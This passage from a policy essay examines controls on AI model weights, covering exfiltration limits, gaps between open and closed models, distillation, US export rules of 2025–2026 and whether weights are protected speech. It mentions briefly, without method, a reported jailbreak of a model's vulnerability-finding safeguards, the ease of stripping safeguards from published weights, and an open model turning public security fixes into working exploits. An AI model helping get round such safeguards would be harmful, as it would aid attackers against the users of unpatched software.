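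Nobody can recall a model once it is released, as people on both sides of the debate agree. Howard (2024), in *Politicians can’t change math*, started from this fact in opposing a California bill that would have made developers vouch for their models even after other people had modified them. Anyone can change the weights of a released model, so no developer could honestly give that assurance. Howard feared that the bill would therefore stop developers from releasing models at all, which means he expected the control to work, while people conclude from the shirt that such controls fail.

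Their size makes model weights easier to protect before a copy escapes. An employee could carry 671 gigabytes out on a portable drive, but sending that much over a network unnoticed is much harder than sending five lines of Perl. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold its weights to one megabit per second, the 90-minute transfer would take two months.

### Buying time

A control that eventually fails can still be worth having if it lasts long enough. The best-known case for guarding weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND. It argues that protection will matter more as models become more capable. Muffett quoted that sentence in order to reject it. The report considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states and defines five levels of security. A summary with the same title, from Irregular,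 a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct attack methods.

Grading security like this makes sense only if keeping criminals out is worthwhile even when a determined state might still get in. Under the T-shirt argument, one copy abroad is total failure, so partial security has no value. That was reasonable for a program people were emailing to each other for fun, but an intelligence service that steals a model has good reasons not to share it.

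Another co-author, Sella Nevo, was more worried about future models than current ones. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he called it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. He was roughly right about hacking, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

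AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) argues directly for delay. It describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar models without the safeguards. In AISI's tests, the leading open-weight models matched closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

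A few months help only if defenders use them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on what is measured. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using data on the length of tasks models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

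The US government's testers estimated a longer gap, about eight months for DeepSeek V4, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

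None of these figures measures how much of the gap comes from keeping weights secret. Some of it would exist anyway, because the leading companies can spend more on training. But if someone stole a frontier model and posted it online, the gap would close almost immediately.

Hardware adds a further delay for most people. According to the guide on Kimi K3's page, the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen B200s. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running it on sixteen older chips in two servers. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips.

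Muffett's counterexample is that people run 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs for fun. This is possible if they compress the model and accept slow answers. Anyone with money can also rent better chips by the hour, so hardware probably holds back hobbyists more than organized criminals. Even hobbyists aren't held back for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

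### Rivals who don't need a copy

However well a company guards its weights, the delay ends when someone else trains an equally good model and gives it away. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

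Withers had expected rising costs and secrecy to widen the gap between open and closed models. It is hard to tell whether he was right. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk, but in the study of 17 benchmarks, the overall gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

This parallels the Linux half of Muffett's Unix story, and it is a better argument against controlling AI than the T-shirt. The control can fail without a leak if one capable developer outside its reach decides to publish. With RSA, any good programmer who had read the 1977 method could be that developer. Very few organizations can train a model like Kimi K3, so a government that wants to slow them down can try to restrict their access to chips, which, unlike code, can't be sent over the internet.

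A rival can also use distillation, which means putting large numbers of questions to a stronger closed model and training its own model on the answers. The weights never leave the owner's servers, so guarding them doesn't prevent this, but the owner can limit or ban customers who seem to be doing it.

Distillation may not transfer all of a model's abilities. A joint assessment by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models, despite its coding results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. This could happen because closed models refuse many requests to write attacks, leaving a rival few examples to learn from. Epoch AI's figures would fit that explanation. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on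 cyber* found a longer gap in cyber ability than the four months Epoch AI had measured for general ability in May.

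## Export controls on AI models, 2025 and 2026

The US government has tried two ways of applying export controls to AI models, both under the Commerce Department rules that began covering commercial encryption at the end of 1996. In January 2025 it issued a general rule on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent a letter about two models to one company, which complied the same day.

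### The rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was mostly about chips, but it also created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, used computation as a rough measure of what a model could do. Companies would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, and the bureau would normally have refused. Companies based in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have been exempt if they met security requirements.

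The bureau's reasoning began much like the T-shirt argument. It noted that anyone can copy weights with ordinary equipment, and that if a set got out even once, "it would be difficult to prevent further dissemination across the world". But it concluded that officials should therefore examine every export before the first copy escaped. This conclusion and the claim that compact code cannot be controlled can both be right, depending on where the first copy is. Back's program was on a public mailing list before any official could have looked at it, while the weights of the best closed models were still on their owners' servers.

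The rule exempted published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it considered the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also judged that, for now, the benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks. Small research groups could use published weights to study safety, for example, and small companies had built some of the best translation apps on them. Developers could even have given a published model a fair amount of extra training without making the result subject to export controls.

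The exemption also covered closed models that were less capable than the best open one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when they can download a better one. In 1997, by contrast, Commerce kept Karn's disk under control even though foreigners already had the software. Under the exemption, a Chinese company could have freed American models from American export controls by publishing a better open model. The rule would not have covered Kimi K2.5 even if its weights had been secret, because Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with about a seventeenth of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

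The bureau still let people abroad use the most advanced closed models through apps and APIs, which other software uses to send requests to a model. It also didn't require companies from the US and its 18 partners to get a license before letting their foreign employees work with controlled weights.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster confirmed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that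 this also removed 4E091. Nobody can therefore say from experience whether a license requirement for weights would have worked.

The November rule focuses on computing power instead. A chip can't be sent over the internet, but a Chinese company can use the internet to train a model on chips in another country's data center. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit that Morrison Foerster gives is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than the thousands that companies use to train a leading model.

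### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was widely available, while Mythos was mostly restricted to vetted organizations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person in the world, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

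Anthropic announced that it had to suspend access for foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States, including foreign national Anthropic employees" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press, the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late the same Friday. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

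This was the idea behind the "deemed export" rule, which treats disclosing something to a foreigner inside the country as sending it abroad. Back's T-shirt caption had mocked the same idea. When Ian Goldberg wore his shirt among foreign students, it led only to an argument on a mailing list. Anthropic, however, had received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, and taking the rule literally meant that Americans lost access to the models too.

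The ordinary deemed-export rule might not have covered most of these users, because it applies to technology and source code, and someone who types a question into Fable receives neither the code nor the weights. Commerce instead used its power to inform a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that particular exports need a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never before extended one to every foreigner in the world.

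Just Security also pointed out that this conflicted with the administration's earlier position. In 2025 Commerce had condemned the Diffusion Rule as a burden that would have stifled innovation. Yet the rule had deliberately left out foreign customers and foreign employees, and the June letter covered both.

The government didn't publish the letter, and accounts of its purpose differ. Reuters obtained a copy and reported that the department was worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that Anthropic understood that officials were concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other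 models could do the same things. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason, from a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

Whether the order is justified depends on the reason for it. Cutting off customers is a sensible way to stop distillation, but it protects much less against hackers if they can get the same help from another model.

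Tech Policy Press describes two standards a government could use. It could control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could control any model with a dangerous ability, even if similar models are available elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule used the first standard when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and Anthropic in effect asked for the same treatment in June. The second standard is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. A serious argument for it is that a government that waits for proof may act only after the ability has spread. But the second standard can apply to nearly every leading model, and Commerce has not published the test it used.

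According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had authorized Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners by the end of June. General access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government had in practice started to license AI models, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

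### Fable and PGP

People almost immediately compared the order with the 1990s encryption controls. TechCrunch's *From PGP to Mythos* (2026) called its subject "a brief history of export controls that didn't stop anyone". It argued that attempts to stop the spread of security software had been ineffective for 30 years, and that it was unclear why Mythos would be different.

Fable may have been easier to control than PGP because its users had only accounts, not the model itself. People who had PGP could keep running the program and give copies to their friends whatever the government said. When Anthropic stopped answering Fable users' requests, they had nothing left to run or pass on. The order cut off foreign users within a day, which no encryption control had done to PGP users.

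TechCrunch's headline is also too sweeping about the 1990s. The controls did hold back companies such as Qualcomm and Netscape, just as the June order held back Anthropic.

However, the June order was an easy test, showing only that an American company would turn off a service on servers it controlled. If someone had already stolen the weights of Mythos, the order would have had no effect on the thief, and TechCrunch's history supports this point. It is also unclear whether the order prevented any attacks in 19 days.

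Tech Policy Press is mistaken when it says that debates after the encryption lawsuits "settled that intangible code can be controlled". The government did control code, but neither Bernstein's case nor Junger's ended with a final ruling on whether the Constitution allowed it.

### After publication

Commerce could not have done to Kimi K3 what it did to Fable. Moonshot is a Chinese company, and even if it had wanted to help, it could not have switched off copies on other people's computers. Published weights also make safety problems harder to fix. When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed model, its owner can change the safeguards for every user at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025 that anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards, and releasing an improved version leaves the old copies unchanged.

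A government can still tell businesses not to use a model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models (The Record, "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", November 2026). They found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

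These restrictions could work for the same reason that encryption controls worked on Netscape. A federal contractor has contracts to lose and employees who might report it. Enforcement would be harder once a company had retrained a Chinese model on its own data and renamed it, but the government could require contractors to disclose where their models came from.

A ban on business use is meant to solve a different problem, though. It could keep an untrustworthy model out of a power station, but it would not stop criminals from using a capable model, because they do not seek federal contracts.

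The government could go further and forbid American cloud companies from hosting a particular model. Banning a model as large as Kimi K3 would be a real nuisance to anyone without their own hardware. But customers could still use a host abroad, and anyone who had saved the weights would still have them.

So far federal policy has mostly been stricter with closed models. Park (2026), writing for the trade site Forkast, reported that the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which officials presented to industry in August, excludes open-weight ones. Closed developers face reviews of up to 30 days, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models are released without review. Park sees this as an unfair advantage for open models. It probably won't persuade many companies to publish their weights, since they would be giving away a model that cost a fortune to train just to avoid a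 month's delay. But it does mean that the government reviews only closed models, which it could still switch off after release.

### Are weights speech?

To stop publication, a government would have to act beforehand, for example by making American developers apply for a license before posting weights. That would raise the question of prior restraint, as the encryption lawsuits did.

In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla led civil-society groups and academics in a joint comment to the Commerce Department. As Rozenshtein describes it, they warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. They relied on *Bernstein*, *Junger* and similar cases, in which judges had protected source code even though a computer could run it. By the same reasoning, the argument goes, a model should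 not lose protection because a computer can run it.

Weights are a harder case because they look less like source code than like object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs once a program has been compiled. Judge Patel was willing to treat even object code as a language, but the Ninth Circuit explicitly limited its ruling to source code in the opinion it later withdrew.

Rozenshtein disagrees with the comment, arguing in part that people can't read weights. He also takes a more general argument from the law professor Orin Kerr. A padlock isn't speech, even though the best way to explain a new design may be to hand someone the padlock and let them take it apart. Everything conveys information about itself, and if that were enough for protection, robbing a bank would be protected as a lesson in how to rob banks. Rozenshtein would therefore protect code only when what it expresses outweighs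 what it does, and he thinks weights mostly do things.

He considers two replies. The first is that weights are scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, which few people can read either. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model and seldom as a description of anything. The second is that a ban might violate users' rights, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code. He accepts that this is possible, but points out that most people use AI through a company's servers and don't need the weights.

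Rozenshtein is probably right about a company that releases a model like Kimi K3 for customers to run. His argument is less convincing for a researcher who posts a small model's weights so that colleagues can examine how it works. The colleagues would need software to do this, but most scientific data also requires software. His answer about users has also become weaker since he wrote it in April 2024. In June 2026, everyone who depended on Fable lost access overnight because of a government letter, while people running downloaded models kept theirs.

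Even if a court decided that weights were speech, the government could win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios had sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed that the First Amendment applied to the code but upheld an order forbidding Corley to distribute it, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally. Another appeals court later left restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns in place, although, as Rozenshtein notes, a dissenting judge cited *Corley* in favor of protecting the files.

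A company called Copyleft sold a DeCSS T-shirt with DVD-decryption code printed on it. The makers of the RSA shirt had avoided legal trouble, but in 2000 the DVD industry's licensing body added Copyleft to a separate California lawsuit over the code. The studios had won the legal argument, but DeCSS stayed on the internet because people had already made too many copies.

No American court is known to have ruled on whether publishing model weights is protected speech. The Diffusion Rule might have led to a case, but it exempted published weights, so the people most likely to sue on free-speech grounds had very little to challenge.
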